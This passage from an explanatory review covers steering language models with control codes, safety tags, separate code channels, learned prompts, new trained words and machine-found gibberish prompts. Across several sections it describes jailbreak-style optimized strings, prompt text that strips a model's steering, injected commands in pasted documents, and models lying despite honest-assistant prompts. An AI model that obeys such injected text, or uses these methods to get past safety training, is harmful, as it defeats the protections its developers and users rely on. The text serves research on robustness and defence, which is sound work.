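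$$p_\gamma(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \left(\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, and with $\gamma = 1$ it has its normal effect. Values above 1 exaggerate that effect. Suppose a label raises the probability of the word "makeup" from 10% to 20% and lowers the probabilities of all other words in proportion. With $\gamma = 1.5$ the probability of "makeup" becomes 27%, and with $\gamma = 4$ it becomes 74%.

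For their main test, Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1.5 and had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 prompts on each subject, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Label | Model | No label | With label | Amplified label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health article | Trained with topic labels | 8.01 | 8.26 | 9.07 |
| Health article | Ordinary | 7.75 | 7.79 | 7.66 |
| History article | Trained with topic labels | 5.35 | 5.23 | 7.15 |
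| History article | Ordinary | 5.19 | 5.95 | 6.04 |

Most of the improvement came from amplifying the label. On history, adding the label without amplifying it helped the ordinary model more than the one trained with such labels, presumably because "Topic: History" is readable English. Amplifying the label "Quality Score: 5" also worked better on history with the ordinary model (7.04) than with the model trained on quality scores (6.45). The ratings covered coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, so they measured how good the text was more than how reliably the label controlled it.

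Amplifying a label too much can ruin the text. The researchers gave the model the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. With $\gamma = 1$, the model gave a political reason and then described what Romans wore. With $\gamma = 2$, the reason it gave was Caesar's taste in makeup, and with $\gamma = 4$, the reason was his jewelry.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores and topics do help learning if they are detailed enough. It replaced quality scores of 3, 4 or 5 with two-digit scores, and a fixed set of 576 combinations of topic and format with descriptions that a language model wrote freely for each document.

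| Label before the document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, one digit | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, freely described | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 |

The last row suggests that grouping documents isn't the only way labels help. The five tokens had no meaning and were identical in every labeled document, so they couldn't show which documents belonged together. Adding them still produced a gain of 0.4 points, compared with one point for addresses. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and poor documents, so it may have learned on its own to use them to track quality.

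The same study gives a reason not to judge labels by perplexity during training. Web addresses lowered perplexity quickly, partly because the end of an address often contains words from the page's title, which the model can copy. The other helpful labels had no clear effect on perplexity.

### Tags that warn of unsafe text

Codes can also serve as warnings instead of requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a special token marked unsafe passages. They inserted copies of the token at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of its length, and put none in safe text. The model therefore learned to predict the token whenever a text was becoming unsafe.

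To use the tag, the software keeps several possible continuations of a text at once. It checks how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one and discards the half where the tag is most likely. It then keeps the most probable continuations from the other half and repeats the process. The user never has to see or type the tag. Because the rule only compares continuations with each other, half will survive even if all of them are unsafe.

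Maini and colleagues also rewrote unsafe passages in the training text to explain their dangers, and added examples of refusals and lessons about why certain behavior is harmful. The next table shows how often models complied with harmful requests. Each model was instruction-tuned on data that included safety examples, then fine-tuned on ordinary math problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

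| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | About 8% |

Removing all unsafe text from the training data made the model less safe, possibly because it never learned to recognize such text. This supports the reasoning behind conditional training, that labeling bad text can be better than deleting it.

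When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. Comparing that with 8% overstates the benefit of introducing the tags earlier, because the 8% model also appears to have been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. The drop from 20.0% to 8% is a better estimate of the tags' effect.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more systematically. They introduced the tags and the other changes at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. They also trained another model on only safe text throughout.

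The best point to introduce the tags depended on how the researchers generated text. When the software used the tags to choose between continuations, models trained with tags from the beginning were usually safest. This makes sense because the software relies on the model's estimate of how likely the tag is, which should become more accurate with longer training on tags. With ordinary generation, which ignores the tags, the safest models were usually those that started seeing tags after 20% or 60% of training.

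One exception was attacks using strings of characters that a program had optimized to break the model's safety training. Against these, tag-guided generation was most robust when the changes began after 20% or 60% of training. Models whose changes began later were also trained on fewer tags, rewritten passages and refusals in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of amount. But safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing probably matters too.

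### Tags as an alternative to prompts

All of these labels stand for properties a developer chose in advance. An informal proposal from 2021 would have removed that limit by writing the codes in natural language. If a training document described a medical problem and then gave good advice, a developer would insert "[give correct medical advice]" before the description and put markers around the advice. After enough examples with different goals, a large model might follow bracketed instructions that never appeared in its training data. This resembles instruction tuning, but it would happen during pretraining and use existing text.

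Users could take control of the model by typing the brackets themselves. Developers could require a special token that only authorized users can enter, but attackers might still find ordinary text that has the same effect.

Roger Dearnaley made a broader case for fixed tags in *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, an essay about the results of Korbak and colleagues. ("P(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) He proposed that developers tag every training passage that involves deceit, anger, crime or the pursuit of power, then prevent the model from producing those tags.

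Dearnaley expects tags to control a model more reliably than prompts do. A prompt that describes an honest assistant also fits a story in which the assistant turns out to be a liar, because that plot is common and liars claim to be honest. If the training data is tagged consistently, however, every lie appears inside a deceit tag, so a model that can't produce the tag should not start to lie. Other text in the prompt can also contradict an instruction, whereas software can block a token throughout generation. The software can also track the banned tag's probability at each step to warn that something is pushing the model toward deceit.

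The essay offers this as an intuition, and the evidence for it is mixed. Labels made Korbak and colleagues' models much harder to attack, but determined attacks still made progress. A ban on the deceit tag can only stop lies the model recognizes as lies. Dearnaley also points out that someone has to list the kinds of bad behavior and build a good classifier for each, that a highly capable system might invent kinds not on the list, and that changing the tags means repeating pretraining.

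### A separate channel for the codes

In all the methods so far, the code enters the model in the same stream of tokens as the user's text, so the text can counteract it. To prevent this, Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights. One part of the model, the encoder, receives only codes. The part that generates text can use the encoder's output, but the text cannot change that output.

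The codes describe the content of each short segment of training text. To get them, the researchers ran the text through Gemma 3 and used a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They grouped 7,208 of these features into 844 codes, chosen to cover as much of the training text as possible. This reduces the problem of a fixed list, since developers don't have to guess in advance which few properties users will want to control.

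A model will learn to use such codes only if they help it predict the text. If $C$ is the text so far, $Y$ the next segment and $F$ its codes, the most that the codes can help is

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. This is the uncertainty about the next segment given only the text so far, minus the uncertainty that remains once the codes are known. If the text so far already makes the next segment predictable, the codes add almost nothing and the model has little reason to rely on them. Castillo and colleagues therefore spliced pieces of different documents together, so that the codes often gave information about the next segment that the preceding text did not.

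One experiment compared Mancelle-3B with models that received their steering request in the prompt. Each model had to express a concept in its answers while another language model added text to the prompt to try to remove that concept. The last two columns show how much of each method's original concept score remained after this attack and after a second attack by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

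| Model | Form of the request | Left after written attacks | Left after trained attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such requests | Instruction in the prompt | 85% | 69% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow such requests | List of codes in the prompt | 73% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Instruction in the prompt | 26% | – |
| SmolLM3 3B | Instruction in the prompt | 19% | – |
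| Mancelle-3B | Codes in a separate channel | 92% | – |

The trained attacker removed the concept almost completely in 2 of 37 cases with Mancelle-3B, compared with 21 of 47 for Pythia with instructions and 11 of 33 for Pythia with codes.

The two Pythia rows compare codes and natural language in the same base model. Neither was more robust overall, so Mancelle-3B's robustness seems to come mainly from the separate channel and the way the model learned to use it. A smaller experiment, with models of about 400 million weights trained on the same data, supports this. A model with a separate channel kept a concept score of at least 1.25 out of 2 under attack, while the best result for a model without one was 0.83. Before any attack, instructions steered Pythia more strongly than codes did, and more strongly than the separate channel steered Mancelle-3B, though Castillo and colleagues say their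 setup favored the instructions.

Users don't have to choose among the 844 codes themselves, because the researchers also built a translator that turns a one-sentence description of a concept into a set of codes. Steering this way was nearly as robust (88% after the written attacks).

The method has considerable drawbacks. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen2.5, which had trained on far more text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating their training data almost ten times. They repeated it because labeling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining. The channel also isn't completely secure. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internal activity can remove most of the steering. When nobody sets the codes, the model predicts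 its own from the text, which an attacker might be able to manipulate.

### Codes in chat models

In chat models, control codes surround natural-language requests. Role markers, for example, show whether the developer, the user or the model wrote each part of a conversation. The chat software adds these markers automatically, so most users never see them.

Other codes control how much a model reasons before it answers. Users of Qwen3, a family of open models Alibaba released in 2025, can turn reasoning on or off by adding a short flag to a message. The software can also turn it off by placing an empty reasoning section at the start of the answer, so the model goes straight to its reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from the same year, have a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort in the system message, which comes before the conversation. Their format also uses markers to separate the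 reasoning from the answer meant for the user.

Codes are more exact than sentences for these purposes. "Think about this, but not for too long" doesn't specify how long is too long, while the training examples labeled "low" define what that setting means. Exactness matters even more for the software around the model. A chat program has to detect where the reasoning ends to display only the answer. A special token marks that point unambiguously, whereas a phrase such as "Here is my answer" could also occur in the middle of the reasoning. Codes are also short, which is useful because the software repeats them in every turn of a conversation.

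The other advantage is separation from the user's text. A role marker is a single item in the model's vocabulary, and if a user types its characters, the software can make sure the model receives them as ordinary text. A flag that users type into their messages, like the one in Qwen3, lacks this protection, so a pasted document that happens to contain it might change how the model answers.

Even a secure role marker only identifies who wrote a text. The model still has to learn from training not to obey a command inside a pasted document, although the command arrives in the same stream of tokens as the user's real request.

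## Can codes that mean nothing in English steer just as well?

Researchers have found that meaningless prompts, such as a jumble of unrelated words or a list of numbers, can steer models well, sometimes better than clear English does. This is hard to explain if prompts work only because of what their words mean in ordinary text.

A meaningless code can work if developers train the model on it, as they did with the random strings that replaced web addresses in pretraining. Training data is harder to credit when researchers leave the model unchanged and search for an input that produces the right output. The inputs they have found this way often look like nothing in the model's training data.

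### Fitting the code to the model

CTRL's developers kept each code fixed and adjusted the model's weights. A learned prompt reverses this by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the code. With $c$ for the prompt, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the wanted output and $\theta$ for the frozen weights, the goal is

$$\max_{c} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid c, x).$$

The basic method has four steps:

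1. Put a few new vectors in front of the input. Each is a list of numbers as long as a token's embedding, but it doesn't have to match any token.
2. Run the frozen model on a training example and measure the probability it assigns to the right output.
3. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the vectors would affect that probability, then move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises it. This is gradient descent.
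4. Repeat with many examples, save the vectors, and put them in front of every new input.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) used a more powerful version that also trains the prefix's values in every later layer of the model. One task was to turn data such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into a sentence. In early tests, GPT-2 failed at tasks like this when given a plain instruction. With a learned prefix of about 250,000 numbers, 0.1% of the model's size, it scored 69.7 BLEU on restaurant descriptions, compared with 68.2 when the whole model was fine-tuned. Training only the input vectors, as in the steps above, scored at most 62.2.

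Starting from English words still helped when training data were scarce (50 to 500 examples). Prefixes that started from random numbers did badly and varied a lot between runs, while prefixes that started from the model's values for real words did much better. Relevant words such as "summarization" were slightly better starting points than "elephant" or "divide", but even those beat random numbers. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from starting with values the model could already process, and only a little from what the words meant.

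A learned prompt's starting point matters less in larger models. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained only the prompt vectors added to the input of Google's T5 models. In the smaller models, prompts that started as random vectors did clearly worse than prompts that started as common words or the names of the possible answers. At 11 billion weights, the difference disappeared. Learned prompts also matched full fine-tuning at that size on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tests, and even a prompt of one vector gave strong results.

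A T5 model with learned prompts scored higher on SuperGLUE than GPT-3 did with written prompts, even though GPT-3 is over 220 times larger. This is weak evidence of which kind of prompt is better, because each learned prompt was trained on a full training set, while GPT-3 had only the examples that fit in its context.

The learned prompts were mostly unreadable, though not entirely random. When Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens closest to each vector, they found words that didn't form an instruction but often fell into related groups, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". For a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on nature or science, the prompts were often close to "science" and "technology".

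These experiments also give evidence that pretraining affects how well a model responds to prompts that aren't words. T5 was originally pretrained to fill gaps in text, with special tokens marking each gap, so it had never read an intact passage or continued one. Learned prompts worked well with only two of the five sizes of this version, and some of the other sizes never learned to produce a valid answer on many tasks. After extra pretraining to continue ordinary text, for 10% as many steps as the original training, learned prompts worked reliably at every size.

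### New words in ordinary sentences

A learned prompt usually goes in front of every input for a task. Neologism learning, the method used to create the new words for Gemma 3, instead gives the user a single word to place in an ordinary sentence. Training leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so without the word it behaves exactly as before.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) gave Google's Gemma model requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". Gemma never met the length limits in their test, but it met them much more often when they replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on answers of the right length. A second new word was meant to make answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always answers 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so it has only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly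 chosen number in 100 guesses, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

In the later experiments with Gemma 3, a new word for short answers cut the average length from 787 words to about 55, below the 90-word average of the training answers. A word for single-sentence answers also worked almost perfectly. A word for long answers worked much less well. It raised the average from 778 words to about 1,040, while the training answers averaged 1,512. An English description did about as well as this word, so the limit probably came from the model rather than the kind of prompt.

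To get each description, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions, such as what kind of responses the new word refers to, and had a larger model condense the replies into one instruction. Using the description in place of the new word shows whether it has the desired effect, but not whether it is accurate. For the word that meant "wrong answers", the description told the model, among other things, to reply with random words or strings of characters, although the training answers were supposed to be incorrect rather than incoherent. The description still scored higher than the new word, presumably because the judge rated how wrong each answer was and counted nonsense as very wrong.

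Gemma's one-word synonyms are even less reliable. It gave "small", "tiny" and "little" for the "wrong answers" word, and "unmatched" and "unique" for the flattery word. The researchers had started both embeddings from the word "single", so these synonyms probably reflect the starting point as well as the training.

Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant single-sentence answers. Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. A person might also respond to this odd request with a short answer, but few people would think of making it.

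Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a trait that is much harder to demonstrate, "an answer that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable". Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the new word and 28.1% with five examples in the prompt.

A new word's flexibility depends on how varied its training was. The researchers first trained each word in a single sentence. They then trained other words for about ten times as many steps, using sixteen different sentences, six of which asked for the opposite of the trait. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each version closed, averaged over five traits.

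| Request | One training sentence | Sixteen training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 101% | 94% |
| Other wordings | 75% | 96% |
| "Not" before the new word | 76% | 89% |
| Two new words together | 52% | 76% |

So a learned code can lose some of its effect when the sentence around it changes, much as GPT-2's accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues reworded its commands. More varied training helped in both cases.

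In another experiment, written instructions did at least as well as newly trained words on two traits. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two new words for Mistral 7B and compared them with the instructions they had used to generate the training answers.

| Prompt | Average length | Suitability for children (1–10) |
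|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 303 words | 3.0 |
| Written instruction | 55 words | 6.9 |
| New word for that trait | 53 words | 6.1 |
| Both new words | 82 words | 4.1 |

Using the two words together weakened both effects, especially the child-friendly style. The researchers didn't test the two English instructions together, so it's unclear whether they would have combined any better.

### Instructions for the wrong task

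In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, models often learned as fast from irrelevant instructions as from good ones. The irrelevant text still affected them, since they generally did much worse with nothing between the two statements than with, for example, a remark about boiling bonito flakes. Punctuation had a large effect in the irrelevant prompts, so these prompts may have helped partly by marking where one statement ended and the next began.

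A result from T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion weights, is harder to explain. The model received no labeled examples, so it had no chance to learn the prompt as a code. Yet when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", it correctly judged whether one statement followed from another 78% of the time, the same score as with a proper question. It would have scored 52.7% if it had been judging grammar. Averaged over all the prompts, however, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones.

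The meaning of the answer words made a much larger difference. After 32 training examples, a model that had to answer "yes" when the second statement followed from the first was 22.2 points more accurate than one that had to answer "no". Models also learned more slowly when the answers were arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog". The models clearly relied on the usual meanings of "yes" and "no", even when they made little use of the question.

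People also cope with irrelevant instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) gave paid participants the same kinds of prompt. When the prompt contained an irrelevant complaint about Middle English, people judged whether the second statement followed from the first in 79% of cases, and the models did so in 67% to 83%. Good results with irrelevant text therefore don't show that models ignore meaning, since people also seem to default to this task.

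People and most of the models did respond differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose statements for which the misleading task and the default task had opposite answers. People usually did the task they were given, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 often did the default one. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the newest model tested, so the experiment can't show whether models from 2025 or 2026 still have the problem, though GPT-4's results suggest it has at least become smaller.

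### Prompts that read as gibberish

A program can also search for a prompt made of real tokens. It starts with a string, uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the right answers more probable, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The result usually looks like nonsense. One search for a prompt to make a model name the continent a place belongs to found "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which goes between the place and the answer. With OPT-1.3B, this worked better than the plain wording "belongs to the continent of".

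Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared prompts for 24 such kinds of fact:

| Prompt for OPT-1.3B | Correct answers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 28.8% | 400 |
| Tokens found by a program | 46.1% | 30,300 |
| Learned vectors | 58.0% | – |

The machine-found prompts were far less familiar to the model than the English ones, yet much more accurate. Gonen and colleagues had found that familiar prompts tend to work better, but they tested only prompts in ordinary language. Familiarity may help someone choose between readable prompts, but a prompt may not need it to work.

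However, the comparison favored the programs, which had up to 1,000 training facts for each kind of question. The handwritten prompts had no such training, and their score is an average over several paraphrases. Nonsense prompts can also contain useful hints. "Antarctica" is itself a possible answer, so it may have shown the model that the answer should be a continent. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* cites a comparison on SuperGLUE in which handwritten prompts did better on average than machine-found ones.

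In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models newer and larger than OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, can also use text that people can't read. They shuffled the words of a passage and added exclamation marks. A program then replaced tokens one at a time, keeping the changes that most helped two small models reconstruct the original. Finally, other models answered plain English questions about the unreadable version.

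| Model and questions | Original text | Unreadable version | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, invented facts | 97% | 93% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| Llama 3 70B, simple arithmetic | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, simple arithmetic | 95% | 53% | 25% |

The search used neither of these models, so the strings don't depend on a quirk of one model. But they still carry some meaning. The unreadable version of a problem about starfish still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and the number 14. Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the relevant words. The strings worked much worse than the original text for arithmetic, where the relations between the words matter more.

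The same researchers fine-tuned base models on unreadable instructions paired with normal answers. These models followed ordinary instructions about as well as models tuned on readable ones, winning 49.7% of comparisons on average. However, models can learn to follow instructions from answers alone, which weakens this evidence. On one common-sense test, Llama 3 8B scored higher after training with random tokens as instructions (56.9%) or with no instructions (60.4%) than with readable ones (53.0%).

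### Does natural language's flexibility answer the objection?

A common reply to these cases is that each code was found for a single purpose. The continent prompt doesn't help find someone's birthplace, and each of Gemma 3's new words needed its own training answers. A user who wants something else can type a sentence and get a result at once, without collecting examples or needing access to the model's weights.

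This reply supports using natural language for requests that nobody had prepared for, where its advantage was clearest. It doesn't show that a prompt must resemble the training data to work well. Pretraining determines how a model responds to every possible input, including inputs that no document contains, and a search can find useful ones among them.

The reply also overstates the difference between codes and words. Ordinary words got their embeddings from gradient descent too, during pretraining. "Short" works in almost any sentence because it appeared in a huge variety of contexts during training, whereas a new word may have appeared in only one. Broader training made Gemma's new words more flexible, so part of the difference comes from the range of training rather than from English itself.

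A learned code can also serve a fairly broad purpose. Lester and colleagues trained a prompt for answering questions about Wikipedia passages, then used it on questions about textbooks. With this prompt, a model scored 66.8 out of 100, compared with 54.3 for a model they fully fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia questions.

Learned codes can also work in combinations that were absent from training. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one token for each of 15 requirements, such as answering in German or using 70 to 90 words. They then froze these tokens and trained another to join them, using only pairs drawn from 11 of the requirements. The next table shows how often models met three requirements at once when the joining token had not been trained on at least one of the three.

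| Model | Written instructions | Learned codes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4% | 68.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.0% | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2% | 39.5% | 52.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 30.9% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 26.7% |

Codes did better than instructions on the Qwen models and slightly worse on the other three. Without the joining token, Qwen3 8B did much worse, meeting all three requirements only 33.2% of the time. Putting the word "and" between the codes raised this to 47.1%, so an English word helped even among codes.

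These combinations were new, but each requirement in them already had its own trained token. The researchers would have to train another token to add a sixteenth requirement, so the experiment shows more flexibility than the reply suggests but doesn't let users request something new immediately.

The codes also got their meaning from English. Each token started as the average of the embeddings in a written instruction, and training made the model respond to the token as it did to the instruction. The codes are therefore a kind of shorthand for natural language, although on the Qwen models they combined better than the instructions they came from.

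Using learned codes and instructions together beat instructions alone on every model tested, by as much as 12.7 points for Llama 3 8B. Codes alone were more sensitive than instructions to the order of three requirements, and with four requirements they became unstable. Radevski and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion weights, so it is unclear whether adding learned codes to instructions would help a much larger model as much.
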